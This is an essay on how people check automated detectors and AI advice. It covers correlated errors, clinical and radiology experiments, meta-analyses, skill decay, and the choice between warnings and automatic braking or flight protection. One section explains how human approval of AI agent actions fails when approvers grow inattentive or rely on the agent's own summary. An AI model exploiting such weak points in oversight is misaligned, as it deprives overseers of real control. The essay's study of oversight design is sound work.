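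Many workplaces combine the two. A controller listens to every readback but also decides whether to act on each alarm. If the controller acts on a share *a* of the correct alarms about errors they missed, the joint detection rate is *h* + (1 − *h*) × *d* × *a*. In the example, this rate falls from 94% to 87% if *a* is one half.

A person and a detector can be combined more effectively if both report how strong their evidence is, instead of only yes or no. If their evidence is independent and follows bell curves, the square of the combined *d′* (the distance between the curves) is the sum of the squares of the two separate values. A person with a *d′* of 1.5 and a detector with a *d′* of 2 would reach 2.5 together. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the person would catch 44% of errors alone, the detector 64%, and the combination 80%. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting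 human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reports that combining independent human and AI judgements statistically has a good record of beating both. It is much less clear what happens when a person sees the AI's answer before deciding.

### When both miss the same errors

All these formulas assume independence. In a parallel check, the detector helps only by catching errors that the person misses. In the example, the person misses 20 errors in 100. An independent detector would miss 30% of those 20, leaving six. If it missed 60% of them because the same cases are hard for both, 12 would get through, and if it missed all of them, it would add nothing. Its overall detection rate could be 70% in all three cases, so testing the detector alone would not reveal the difference.

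In a series check, where a person reviews each alarm the detector raises, weaknesses shared by the person and the detector mainly let false alarms through. If the detector's false alarm rate is 10% and an independent person accepts 5% of those false alarms, the rate falls to 0.5%. If whatever misled the detector also misleads the person half the time, the rate falls only to 5%.

The overlap can have several causes. Radio noise can garble a readback for both the software and the controller. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) gives the example of a reviewer and an AI model relying on the same incorrect reference document. The person may also adopt the detector's answer after seeing it, in which case the overlap comes from how the check is organised.

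People also find it hard to allow for overlap between their own evidence and the detector's. When two readers rely on the same features of an image, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also treated its evidence as independent of their own.

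### What the detector adds to the Icelandic controllers

By the earlier estimate, about 16 of the detector's alarms on the Icelandic recordings flagged errors that nobody would otherwise have corrected. Catching them would raise the share of errors caught from 78% to about 97%, with about nine false alarms for each of these errors.

This estimate assumes that the detector does as well on the 19 or so uncorrected errors as on the others. The detector missed 16 errors in all. If all 16 were among the 19 that went uncorrected, it would add only three catches, with 48 false alarms for each. If none were, it would add all 19, with fewer than eight false alarms for each. The researchers could find the actual overlap by comparing the list of missed errors with the list of uncorrected ones, without new recordings.

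The estimate of 16 extra catches also assumes that the controllers would act on every correct alarm, and that they had overlooked the uncorrected errors rather than noticed them and judged them harmless.

### The case for a mediocre detector

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) defends detectors that look too weak to use. It responds to LabSafety Bench, which tested how well AI models recognise hazards in scientific laboratories and concluded that current models were unsafe to deploy because none identified more than 70% of hazards. Radpour objects that this treats the model as if it worked alone. If a researcher spots 80% of hazards and a model spots 70%, together they miss only 6%. A tired researcher on a night shift who spots only 50% would gain more from the model, since the pair would catch 85%.

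The arithmetic is correct if the checks run in parallel and fail independently. Radpour expects their failures to differ because a model doesn't get tired, develop tunnel vision or grow used to a danger after months of routine. But a person and a model can still miss the same hazard for different reasons. A tired researcher may overlook a slow build-up of static electricity, and a model may miss it too if the description of the experiment doesn't mention it.

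Radpour accepts that the benefit depends on people acting on the warnings. Radpour considers errors shared by people and AI the most dangerous kind, but expects them to be uncommon as long as the AI only advises. To show that the pairing works, Radpour cites a clinical study in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. If the AI's only effect was to catch doctors' mistakes, it caught about 45% of them. That is a large gain, but it doesn't show that the AI and the doctors failed independently. For that, the AI would need the same success rate on the cases doctors got right as on the cases they got wrong.

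The argument can hold even if the researcher and the model miss many of the same hazards. Suppose a researcher who finds 80% of hazards unaided acts on every correct warning from the 70% model. The pair then finds more hazards than the researcher alone would, as long as the researcher still finds more than a third of those the model misses. The researcher could therefore become much less watchful before using the model led to more missed hazards. The argument depends on how well people handle the cases the AI gets wrong once they have its answer, which several experiments have measured.

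### Physicians with a failing heart-sound AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The paper calls them physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant judged 40 recordings, half of them abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but made its accuracy fall from 90% in the first block to 60% in the second, 50% in the third and zero in the last. In the last block, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

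The participants' accuracy fell as the AI's did, from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where guessing would score 50%. In the first block, they did worse than the AI, so they would have scored higher by accepting all of its answers. In the later blocks, they did better than the AI, which means they corrected some of its mistakes. But they also did worse than people judging the same sounds without it. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes.

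#### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Half of the participants had to give their own classification before they saw the AI's, and could then revise it. This should protect their judgement from the AI's influence, and the researchers expected it to help, but overall there was no sign of a benefit. In the last block, this group was right 52% of the time, against 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, a difference of little more than one recording in ten is only weak evidence that judging first does harm.

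The group's first answers help explain why. They were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so these participants often had the right answer and then gave it up. Their confidence in their first answers still fell, and it fell before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the AI.

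*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites an earlier experiment with a better result. In that 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, people relied less on wrong AI advice if they had to decide first, although they liked that design less. The two findings are compatible, because a first answer can help only if people are willing to stand by it. Deciding first also takes more time, but a hospital that records the first answers can see how well its staff do unaided and how often the AI's advice leads them to abandon a correct diagnosis.

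The heart-sound AI failed faster than most real systems would, and the participants had only the recordings and a few facts about each patient. A doctor who could examine the patient might notice more. The blocks also came in a fixed order, and the mismatched pictures appeared only in the last one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the pictures from the effect of an AI that was always wrong.

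### Nurses with misleading predictions

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes a larger experiment, with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient. A good rating was high for patients heading for an emergency and low for the others. Participants worked without AI, with a predicted percentage risk of an emergency, with AI notes that highlighted relevant data, or with both.

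Participants' ratings separated emergencies from other cases 53 to 67% better with AI than without it when the predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. These percentages do not translate directly into patients harmed. Most participants were undergraduates, though the analysis allowed for differences in clinical experience.

Adding the notes to the prediction made little difference, even when the data highlighted in the notes did not support the prediction. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo said the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect of the notes.

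Nurses working alone easily handled some of the cases that the algorithm got wrong, which is the kind of difference Radpour's argument relies on. But when they saw a misleading prediction from the algorithm, they repeated its error, consistently mistaking emergencies for ordinary cases and ordinary cases for emergencies.

Wrong suggestions can mislead experienced specialists too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI. Their accuracy was about 80% when the suggestions were right and between 20% and 45% when they were wrong. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it.

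These results count against using a detector that gives a verdict on every case. They apply less directly to the laboratory assistant that Radpour has in mind, which would point out possible hazards without declaring anything safe. It would have fewer chances to mislead people who had judged correctly. But the research on complacency suggests that people could still take its silence as reassurance.

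### Surgeons who overrode false detections

A human check worked much better in a study of brain tumours, *Human-in-the-Loop Enhances Machine Learning Inference* (Zinatullin, Sovetsky and colleagues, 2026). The tumours were gliomas, which spread into healthy brain tissue, so surgeons often can't see where to stop cutting. The researchers used a scanner that works like ultrasound but with infrared light. A simple classifier divided each scan into narrow strips and labelled each one as tumour, damaged tissue or normal tissue, producing a coloured map.

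Five neurosurgeons with no experience of this kind of scan judged 86 scans, 42 from tumours and 44 from healthy white matter. They did so after the operations, so no patient's treatment depended on their answers. The correct answers came from laboratory examination of the tissue.

| | Accuracy | Share of tumours detected |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons with the original scans | 80% | |
| Surgeons with maps of physical measurements | 87% | |
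| Surgeons with the classifier's maps | 94% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with the classifier's maps | 90% | 86% |
| Classifier alone | 84% | 83% |

The surgeons overrode the classifier in 9 of 13 cases where it had wrongly detected a tumour. They knew how gliomas spread, so they could dismiss detections that made no anatomical sense. The classifier lacked this knowledge because it judged each strip separately. The map also showed the surgeons where the suspicious strips were, whereas the nurses had a single number for the whole patient.

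The surgeons' results can't be compared directly with the 84% for the classifier alone, which comes from 460 small blocks of tissue in 23 training scans rather than the 86 scans the surgeons judged. The training scans were also easier than mixed ones because each showed only one kind of tissue. Gemini, a general-purpose AI model, is a better comparison because it judged the same kind of map as the surgeons. The surgeons detected significantly more tumours than Gemini, but their advantage in overall accuracy was small enough to be due to chance. The result of 9 out of 13 also comes from a small sample, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 87%.

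### The results across hundreds of experiments

The glioma result is better than average. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23.

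For a human check, the comparison with the AI alone is the relevant one, because the check is supposed to improve on the AI's output. The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the AI's results worse (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from the same research team:

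| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. That would explain why the human check works for birds but fails for hotel reviews. If so, the check may lose its value as detectors improve, unless people have information the detector lacks, as the surgeons did.

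*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss in the studies from 2022 and 2023, so the early results may have exaggerated the problem. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found the original pattern again in 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the original set. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, since most experiments didn't test the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand.

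In the new analysis, results were better in studies where people and AI did different parts of a task. Other differences between the studies may explain this association, but it fits the glioma result, where the classifier measured the tissue and the surgeons judged whether the pattern made sense.

#### Learning when to trust the AI

Berger and colleagues think the poor average result reflects how researchers designed their experiments. They found that only ten of the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. Without that, people had little chance of discovering when the AI was wrong. When people received both the AI's explanations and the correct answers, people and AI together tended to outperform either alone (*g* = 0.30), although the 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. When people received explanations without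 the answers, the combination did worse (*g* = −0.31).

None of these studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain the result. The quality-control experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer did vary feedback, which led people to use a good aid more but did not stop them from using a bad one. Prompt feedback is also rare in safety-critical work. A radiologist may not learn for months that a scan showed an early cancer, and people get no feedback on errors that are never noticed. An employer could provide some feedback by mixing old cases with known outcomes into the regular work.

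### Does human oversight legitimise poor systems?

If people often fail to correct an algorithm, requiring them to check it may do harm by making everyone else less careful. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, makes this case about software that helps officials decide, for instance, whether to release a defendant before trial or investigate a family for child neglect. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for a person to oversee such decisions, and argues as follows:

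1. Many policies allow governments to use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees each decision.
2. Most research suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them.
3. The condition therefore gives false reassurance, and governments adopt flawed algorithms that they should have rejected.
4. When something goes wrong, agencies and vendors can blame the official who approved the decision.

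The experiments described above support the second step, though less uniformly than Green's wording suggests. Green's earlier work with Yiling Chen also supports it. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts, they gave people pretrial case files with or without a risk score. The score did not make people's decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities because people anchored on it.

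The third step needs evidence beyond a survey of policies. The policies do show that human oversight can be a condition for using an algorithm. For example, Washington State lets its agencies use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only if the results receive meaningful human review. But the survey can't show how many agencies would have rejected an algorithm if human oversight had not been an option.

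Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) reply that the evidence is mixed and that operators have sometimes caught automated systems' errors. They argue that oversight can reduce risk if the person has the power to change the outcome, knows enough about the situation, is in control of their own actions and wants to prevent harm. They also describe a design that uses people more selectively, in which the software lists every answer it can't rule out, acts alone if only one is left, and otherwise has a person choose from the list. For certain tasks, people restricted to such a list made more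 accurate decisions.

This reply shows that oversight can work, which Green's proposal already allows for. The remaining disagreement is mostly about who has to prove that it works, and when. Green has the stronger case here, because the effectiveness of the check varied so much between the heart-sound, nurse and glioma studies that nobody could have predicted it from the checker's job description.

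Some critics would rely less on individual checks. In The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the scholar Price argues that developers should test medical AI with minimal oversight by clinicians, and experts should then audit random samples of its work. Schlicker and colleagues likewise suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy doctor to notice a malfunction, because they can compare results across many patients. Such an audit can reveal that a detector has got worse, but usually too late for the patients whose results it got wrong.

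### Approving an AI agent's actions

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as changing software or sending messages, can be set to ask a person for permission before they act. An agent that asks every time is like an alarm that always sounds. Its requests cover every harmful action, but their predictive value is only the base rate. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, 999 of every 1,000 requests are for safe actions, and after several hundred of these a person has good reason to expect the next one to be safe too.

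It may therefore help to show the person fewer requests. In an invented example, an agent attempts 10,000 actions, of which ten are harmful. A person who has to approve all 10,000 might be so inattentive that they stop only three of the ten. Suppose a detector screens the actions first, flagging 90% of the harmful ones and 2% of the safe ones. The person then gets about 209 requests. If they now stop 80% of the harmful actions they see, they stop about seven. Because this is a series check, the one harmful action the detector misses goes ahead without anyone seeing it, but the person still stops more harmful actions than before. The screening would be a mistake if the person were just as careful with 10,000 requests as with 209.

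The person must also be able to judge the request. Gan and Gan cite interviews in which software developers said that code written by agents was difficult to check. A person who relies on the agent's summary of its planned action can easily share its mistakes. If the agent has mistaken the real database for a test database, its request will describe deleting a test database, and the person will approve it. To catch the mistake, the person or a separate program would have to check the database itself.

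*Cybernetic and Epistemic*, which is about delegating work to agents, connects such problems to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation leaves people with the monitoring, which is what they are worst at. More reliable software can make their monitoring worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI read applications less carefully and performed worse than those with a deliberately imperfect one.

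### How checking skill decays

People may fail to use the skill they have, but they may also lose it. Gan and Gan model an organisation that relies on an automatic checker but expects its staff to take over if the checker fails. Staff skill fades without practice, and practice costs money. While the checker works, more skilled staff catch some additional errors, but a better checker leaves fewer for them to catch. The organisation therefore pays for less practice as the checker improves, even if it bears the full cost of every error and foresees the loss of skill.

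Their simulation compares three checkers after a long period of normal operation:

| Automatic checker | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, staff have stopped practising, and they miss almost four errors in five on the day it fails. Detection then recovers because the organisation starts training again. The best checker still lets fewer errors through on average across working and failed periods (8.8%, against 15.0% with the least informative one), so an organisation that cares only about the average should choose it. One that must catch a particular error at any time, such as a hospital or a nuclear plant, may need more practice than the average justifies. In the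 simulation, guaranteeing 50% detection during any failure raises the total cost with the best checker by about 15%.

These percentages depend on the numbers Gan and Gan chose, but there is some evidence of the effect. They cite a study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, at several medical centres. After the centres introduced AI that points out growths, doctors' detection rate in examinations without the AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so differences between patients or in the doctors' effort may explain part of the drop. In aviation simulator tests, pilots with more recent flying practice flew better by hand.

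Retraining staff after the checker fails may be too slow. Suppose staff lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To stay above the necessary skill level until then, they must start about 37% above it. If their skill is already too low, the organisation can instead accept more false alarms for a while. In the simulation, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases detection from 21.5% to 50.6% on the day the best checker fails.

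All of this assumes that people know the checker has failed. Most of the heart-sound participants did not know, and an organisation that was equally unaware would not start training or lower its threshold for raising an alarm.

Some industries require practice for this reason. In the United States, a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep active status, and an airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. But hours of practice don't show whether someone can still find an error. Gan and Gan recommend planting known errors among clean cases and testing the staff alone, the checker alone, and both together. If *d′*² for the pair is lower than the sum of *d′*² for the staff and *d′*² for the checker, either their evidence overlaps or the staff aren't using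 the checker fully, perhaps because they defer to it when it is wrong. A test with 100 faulty and 100 clean cases can reveal a serious loss of skill but is too small to show a gradual decline from one period to the next.

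## Whether the machine should warn or act

Unlike a warning, an automatic action works even if nobody responds, but if the detector is wrong, the action can do harm before anyone stops it. Engineers have argued for decades about which to choose. In aviation, many start from the principle that a human must have final authority.

### The principle of human command

*Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), written for NASA, sets out the principle of *human-centred automation*, which means automation that works cooperatively with its operators. The first rule of this principle is that "the human operator must be in command". Billings calls this rule an axiom of civil aviation, but it rests on claims that people can dispute.

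One argument for giving the human control is that the human bears the responsibility. US regulations make the pilot in command responsible for the flight and grant that pilot almost unlimited authority. The aerospace engineer Amy Pritchett points out in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* that the pilot stays legally responsible however much automation the aircraft uses. It seems unfair to hold people responsible for something they could not control, so the pilot should have control. But the law could also avoid this unfairness by making manufacturers responsible for what their machines do. Inagaki and Sheridan also warn against blaming operators for an accident just because they had full authority, if they had almost no time to use it.

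Billings also argues that people cope with the unexpected better than machines do. Weather changes unpredictably, and aircraft fail in ways their designers did not foresee, as when an engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart in 1989. People can pick out a faint signal from noise, reason under uncertainty and draw analogies with past experience. Billings thought computers could do this only in narrow, well-understood domains, but that is much less true today. The argument also assumes that the operator is alert and well informed. A radar tracks the car ahead better than a driver who is looking at a phone, no matter how well that driver would handle an unfamiliar emergency.

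A person can command only if there is time to decide. Billings accepts this limit and writes that designers must automate tasks that are too urgent for people to perform effectively. Another guideline allows designers to take away a pilot's power to exceed normal limits only for "truly compelling reasons". The case for human command is much stronger for an alert crew with ten minutes to deal with a strange failure than for a distracted driver with two seconds to brake.

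### A driver who fails to brake

Inagaki and Sheridan use probability to compare a warning with automatic braking for that distracted driver. The computer intervenes only if it judges that the traffic is unsafe and that the driver is not braking.

Write *d* for the probability that the computer recognises a real danger, *n* for the probability that it recognises that the driver is doing nothing, and *r* for the probability that a warned driver responds effectively. If the computer's two judgements fail independently, the share of accidents prevented is:

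warning: *d* × *n* × *r*

automatic braking: *d* × *n*

If the computer recognises 95% of dangers and 98% of inactive drivers, and 70% of drivers heed the warning, then the warning prevents 65% of accidents and automatic braking prevents 93%. Automatic braking prevents more accidents unless every driver heeds every warning, because the two calculations differ only in the share of drivers who heed the warning. It can't prevent all accidents, since the computer overlooks some dangers and some inactive drivers.

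The computer can also intervene when it shouldn't. It may do so when the driver is already braking in real danger, if it recognises the danger but overlooks the braking. This should be rare, because a car's electronics can easily register the brake pedal. The result is only a redundant warning or slightly harder braking. The worse mistake is to intervene when the road is safe and the driver has no reason to brake. Its probability is *f* × *n*, where *f* is the probability that the computer mistakes safe traffic for unsafe.

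That probability is the same for a warning as for automatic braking, but false braking can do much more harm. Inagaki and Sheridan describe the harms without putting values on them, so their formulas show that automatic braking prevents more accidents but not that it does more good overall.

### Where a warning does more good

The expected-cost rule can settle that. Compared with a warning, automatic braking has an advantage only in the cases where the driver would have ignored a justified warning. If preventing an accident gains *B*, that advantage averages (1 − *r*) × *B* for each justified intervention. For each unjustified one, braking does some extra harm, *D*, beyond the harm of a false warning. If *p* is the probability that an intervention is justified, automatic braking is better when

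*p* > *D* / (*D* + (1 − *r*) × *B*)

To continue the example, suppose preventing an accident gains 1,000 units, a false warning loses 1 and false braking loses 50. *D* is then 49 and (1 − *r*) × *B* is 300, so the computer should brake only if its interventions are right at least 14% of the time. A warning is worthwhile if it is right at least 0.14% of the time.

Now take 100,000 occasions on which a driver approaches another car without braking, 100 of them dangerous. The better choice depends on how often the computer mistakes safe traffic for unsafe:

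| | Wrong in 1% of safe cases | Wrong in 0.1% of safe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions that are right | 9% | 49% |
| False interventions | 979 | 98 |
| Accidents prevented by warning | 65 | 65 |
| Accidents prevented by automatic braking | 93 | 93 |
| Net gain from warning | 64,200 | 65,100 |
| Net gain from automatic braking | 44,100 | 88,200 |

With the poorer detector, automatic braking prevents 28 more accidents than a warning does, but its 979 false braking events outweigh that benefit. The two options are equally good when the computer is wrong in about 0.6% of safe cases.

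This calculation favors warnings in one respect, because it assumes that drivers heed 70% of them in both columns, although ten in eleven are false in the first. If drivers became so used to false warnings that they heeded fewer than about 48% of all warnings, automatic braking would be better even with the poorer detector.

The calculation also assumes that the computer decides at the same moment in both cases. Automatic braking can wait for better evidence, whereas a warning must come early enough for the driver to react. If the wait halved the number of false braking events in the first column, automatic braking would gain about 68,600 units and become the better option. A car can also do both, warning early on weak evidence and braking later if the danger remains and the driver has done nothing.

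### A driver who changes lanes into danger

In Inagaki and Sheridan's other case, a driver is about to change lanes into the path of a faster car. The computer infers the driver's intention from signs such as more frequent glances at the side mirror. If it classifies the lane change as unsafe, it can intervene in three ways.

A warning tells the driver not to change lanes. *Soft protection* makes the steering wheel stiffer, but the driver can still turn it by pushing harder. *Hard protection* ignores the driver's steering for a while, and the driver can't override it.

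Hard protection prevents every accident in which the computer correctly recognises both the intention and the danger. With a warning or soft protection, the driver must also give up the lane change. Suppose that the computer recognises 85% of intended lane changes and 95% of dangers, and that drivers give up after 70% of warnings and 85% of soft interventions:

| | Warning | Soft protection | Hard protection |
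|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents prevented | 57% | 69% | 81% |
| What the driver can do if the computer is wrong | Ignore it | Push harder | Nothing until the system allows steering again |

All three are equally likely to be wrong. Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that designers can easily make false interventions rare, because engineers tend to prefer false alarms to misses and because drivers differ in skill and in what they consider dangerous, including how small a gap has to be to alarm them.

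The computer may also detect an intention to change lanes when the driver has none. This mistake is more likely than missing a pressed brake pedal, because the computer has to infer the intention. A warning would then annoy the driver, but the driver might not notice silent protection, because drivers feel it only if they turn the wheel.

#### When the driver should be able to push through

The choice between soft and hard protection depends on what the driver loses when the computer is wrong. If drivers yielded to 85% of justified soft interventions and overrode 90% of unjustified ones, hard protection would prevent 15 more accidents per 100 justified interventions but block 90 more safe lane changes per 100 unjustified ones.

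If an accident counts as 1,000 units of harm and the delay from a blocked lane change counts as 1, hard protection is better as long as more than about 0.6% of interventions are justified. But drivers sometimes change lanes to avoid a hazard, such as a lorry stopped ahead. If every blocked lane change led to an equally serious accident, more than 86% of interventions would have to be justified. If one in 100 did, the figure would be about 6%. Rare emergencies can therefore strongly affect the choice, and designers have the least data on them.

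Aircraft designers disagree about whether flight controls should warn pilots or overrule them. Boeing's controls become heavier as a pilot approaches a limit, but the pilot can still exceed it. Airbus's flight computers prevent the pilot from exceeding some limits at all. Aviation Today (1999) quotes Ron Rogers, an Airbus A320 pilot from the Air Line Pilots Association, on why a pilot might need to pull up hard enough to damage the aircraft. Rogers wrote that too much force may weaken the structure, but "aircraft structural integrity is more severely compromised by terrain impact".

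Billings favors soft limits, citing several cases in which pilots exceeded the permitted forces and nearly always recovered the aircraft, though with damage. Hard limits have the advantage that a pilot can pull the control all the way back at once, without losing time judging how far is safe. Billings concedes that such emergencies are too rare to provide much evidence for either design. A hard limit also gives final authority to the designers, who decided years before the emergency what the pilot may do.

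### What drivers accepted in a simulator

Two driving-simulator experiments tested how people respond to warnings and automatic actions. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2007), in *Support by Warning or by Action*, used a moving-base simulator to study mismatches between what a driver intends and what the traffic allows. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2008), in *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations*, compared an audible alert with an automatic safety action for drivers who might have misjudged the traffic.

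Inagaki and Sheridan report that warnings prevented fewer accidents than automatic action because some drivers disregarded them. Drivers readily accepted a car that braked when they had failed to. They were less willing to accept hard protection against a lane change, although it also prevented more accidents than a warning. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. By that reasoning, cars that prevent an impaired driver from setting off, as the US Congress has demanded, would meet more resistance than automatic braking.

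The simulated computer made no mistakes in judging the traffic or the driver. The drivers therefore can't have resisted hard protection because it wrongly blocked them during the experiment, although they may have worried that it would on a real road. The acceptance of automatic braking is also less informative, because drivers might have been less enthusiastic if they had felt the car brake hard on an empty road.

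Soft protection is one way to deal with this resistance. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that an override might also help when automatic braking is wrong, although the driver would have only a few seconds to use it.

### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking closely resembles the braking case in the model, and evidence from real crashes supports the prediction that acting prevents more accidents than warning. In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US research body, analysed police-reported crashes and found that cars with forward-collision warning alone ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often than cars with neither warning nor automatic braking. For cars with both, the reduction was 50%. Careful drivers may be more likely to buy safety equipment, which could explain part of both reductions but less convincingly explains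 the gap between them.

Some regulators have worried that drivers would stop paying attention if the car could save them. According to Inagaki, this concern led Japan to treat pre-crash braking as a way to make collisions less severe rather than to avoid them. Inagaki argues that drivers have little reason to rely on such a system, because it operates for only a few seconds, too briefly for them to use the attention they save. This is true during the emergency itself, but a driver might still glance at a phone more often on every trip because the car will probably brake if necessary. The crash data suggest that any such effect is smaller than the benefit of the braking.

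In 2021, the US Congress told NHTSA to require systems that first alert the driver to an imminent collision and then brake if the driver does not, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). Claims Journal (2024) reported that NHTSA issued the rule in 2024 and forecast that it would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year.

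#### The proposed delay to 2031

On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed giving major carmakers until September 2031 to comply with its automatic braking rule, two years longer than before, and smaller manufacturers until September 2032. Most new cars already have automatic braking, so the dispute is about how well it must perform. The rule covers speeds of up to 90 miles per hour for collisions with vehicles ahead and up to 45 for collisions with pedestrians (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). Cars must also avoid any contact with a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour. A carmakers' group called this requirement unrealistic and asked a court to overturn the rule (Shepardson, 2025, *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates*).

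NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that 2025 model-year cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light in preliminary tests. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the proposed extension "an unnecessary delay" in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). It found the decision especially puzzling because the government was speeding up the introduction of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

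The test results show that current systems miss some dangers, but a system that sometimes fails to stop in time can still do more good than harm. False braking is the stronger argument for caution. At higher speeds, the sensors have to recognise a danger from further away, and sudden braking is more dangerous for the traffic behind. A crash is also worse, so speed increases both *B* and *D*. The press release gives no rate for false braking, and includes a request to the public and carmakers for data on it and on the risks of unexpected braking. Perez's outlet, The Drive, had earlier reported complaints from hundreds of Nissan Rogue owners that their cars braked for no reason, but complaints don't show how often this happens per mile. Without that rate, nobody can work out whether waiting until 2031 would lead to fewer deaths or more.

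### The fighter jet that pulls itself up

Warnings can work well when a crew has time to respond. Ground proximity warning systems alert airline pilots who are flying towards terrain but leave the pilots to pull up. Billings reports that accidents in which pilots flew into terrain fell sharply after airliners began carrying the systems in 1975. An airliner normally has two pilots, so at least one is likely to hear the warning and be able to act on it.

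A fighter pilot may be flying alone, and tight turns can drain blood from the brain. A pilot who blacks out in a dive can't respond to any warning, so *r* is zero in the model. Some pilots stay conscious but are so absorbed in a target that they lose track of the ground.

The US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in 2014. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override the system.

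The developers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) gave it three priorities in strict order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. Fighter pilots often fly low and dive towards the ground on purpose, so a system that intervened early would interrupt normal flying, and pilots would probably switch it off. Auto GCAS therefore waits until an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

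The delay also makes detection more accurate. A steep dive is poor evidence that something is wrong with a fighter pilot, but a pilot who still hasn't pulled up at the last possible moment has almost certainly lost consciousness or awareness of the ground. By waiting, the system can check the pilot's behaviour without a sensor pointed at the pilot. But waiting also leaves less room for error if the map or the predicted path is wrong, so the system may fail to prevent some crashes that an earlier intervention would have avoided.

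Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, had credited the system with saving eight pilots in seven aircraft by 2019. Such a record is more convincing than most safety claims, because recorded flight data can show that an aircraft was seconds from the ground when the system pulled it up. The count of saved pilots leaves out false interventions. But a needless pull-up lasts a few seconds and normally leaves the aircraft higher and safer than before, so the design suits the problem unusually well.

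### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

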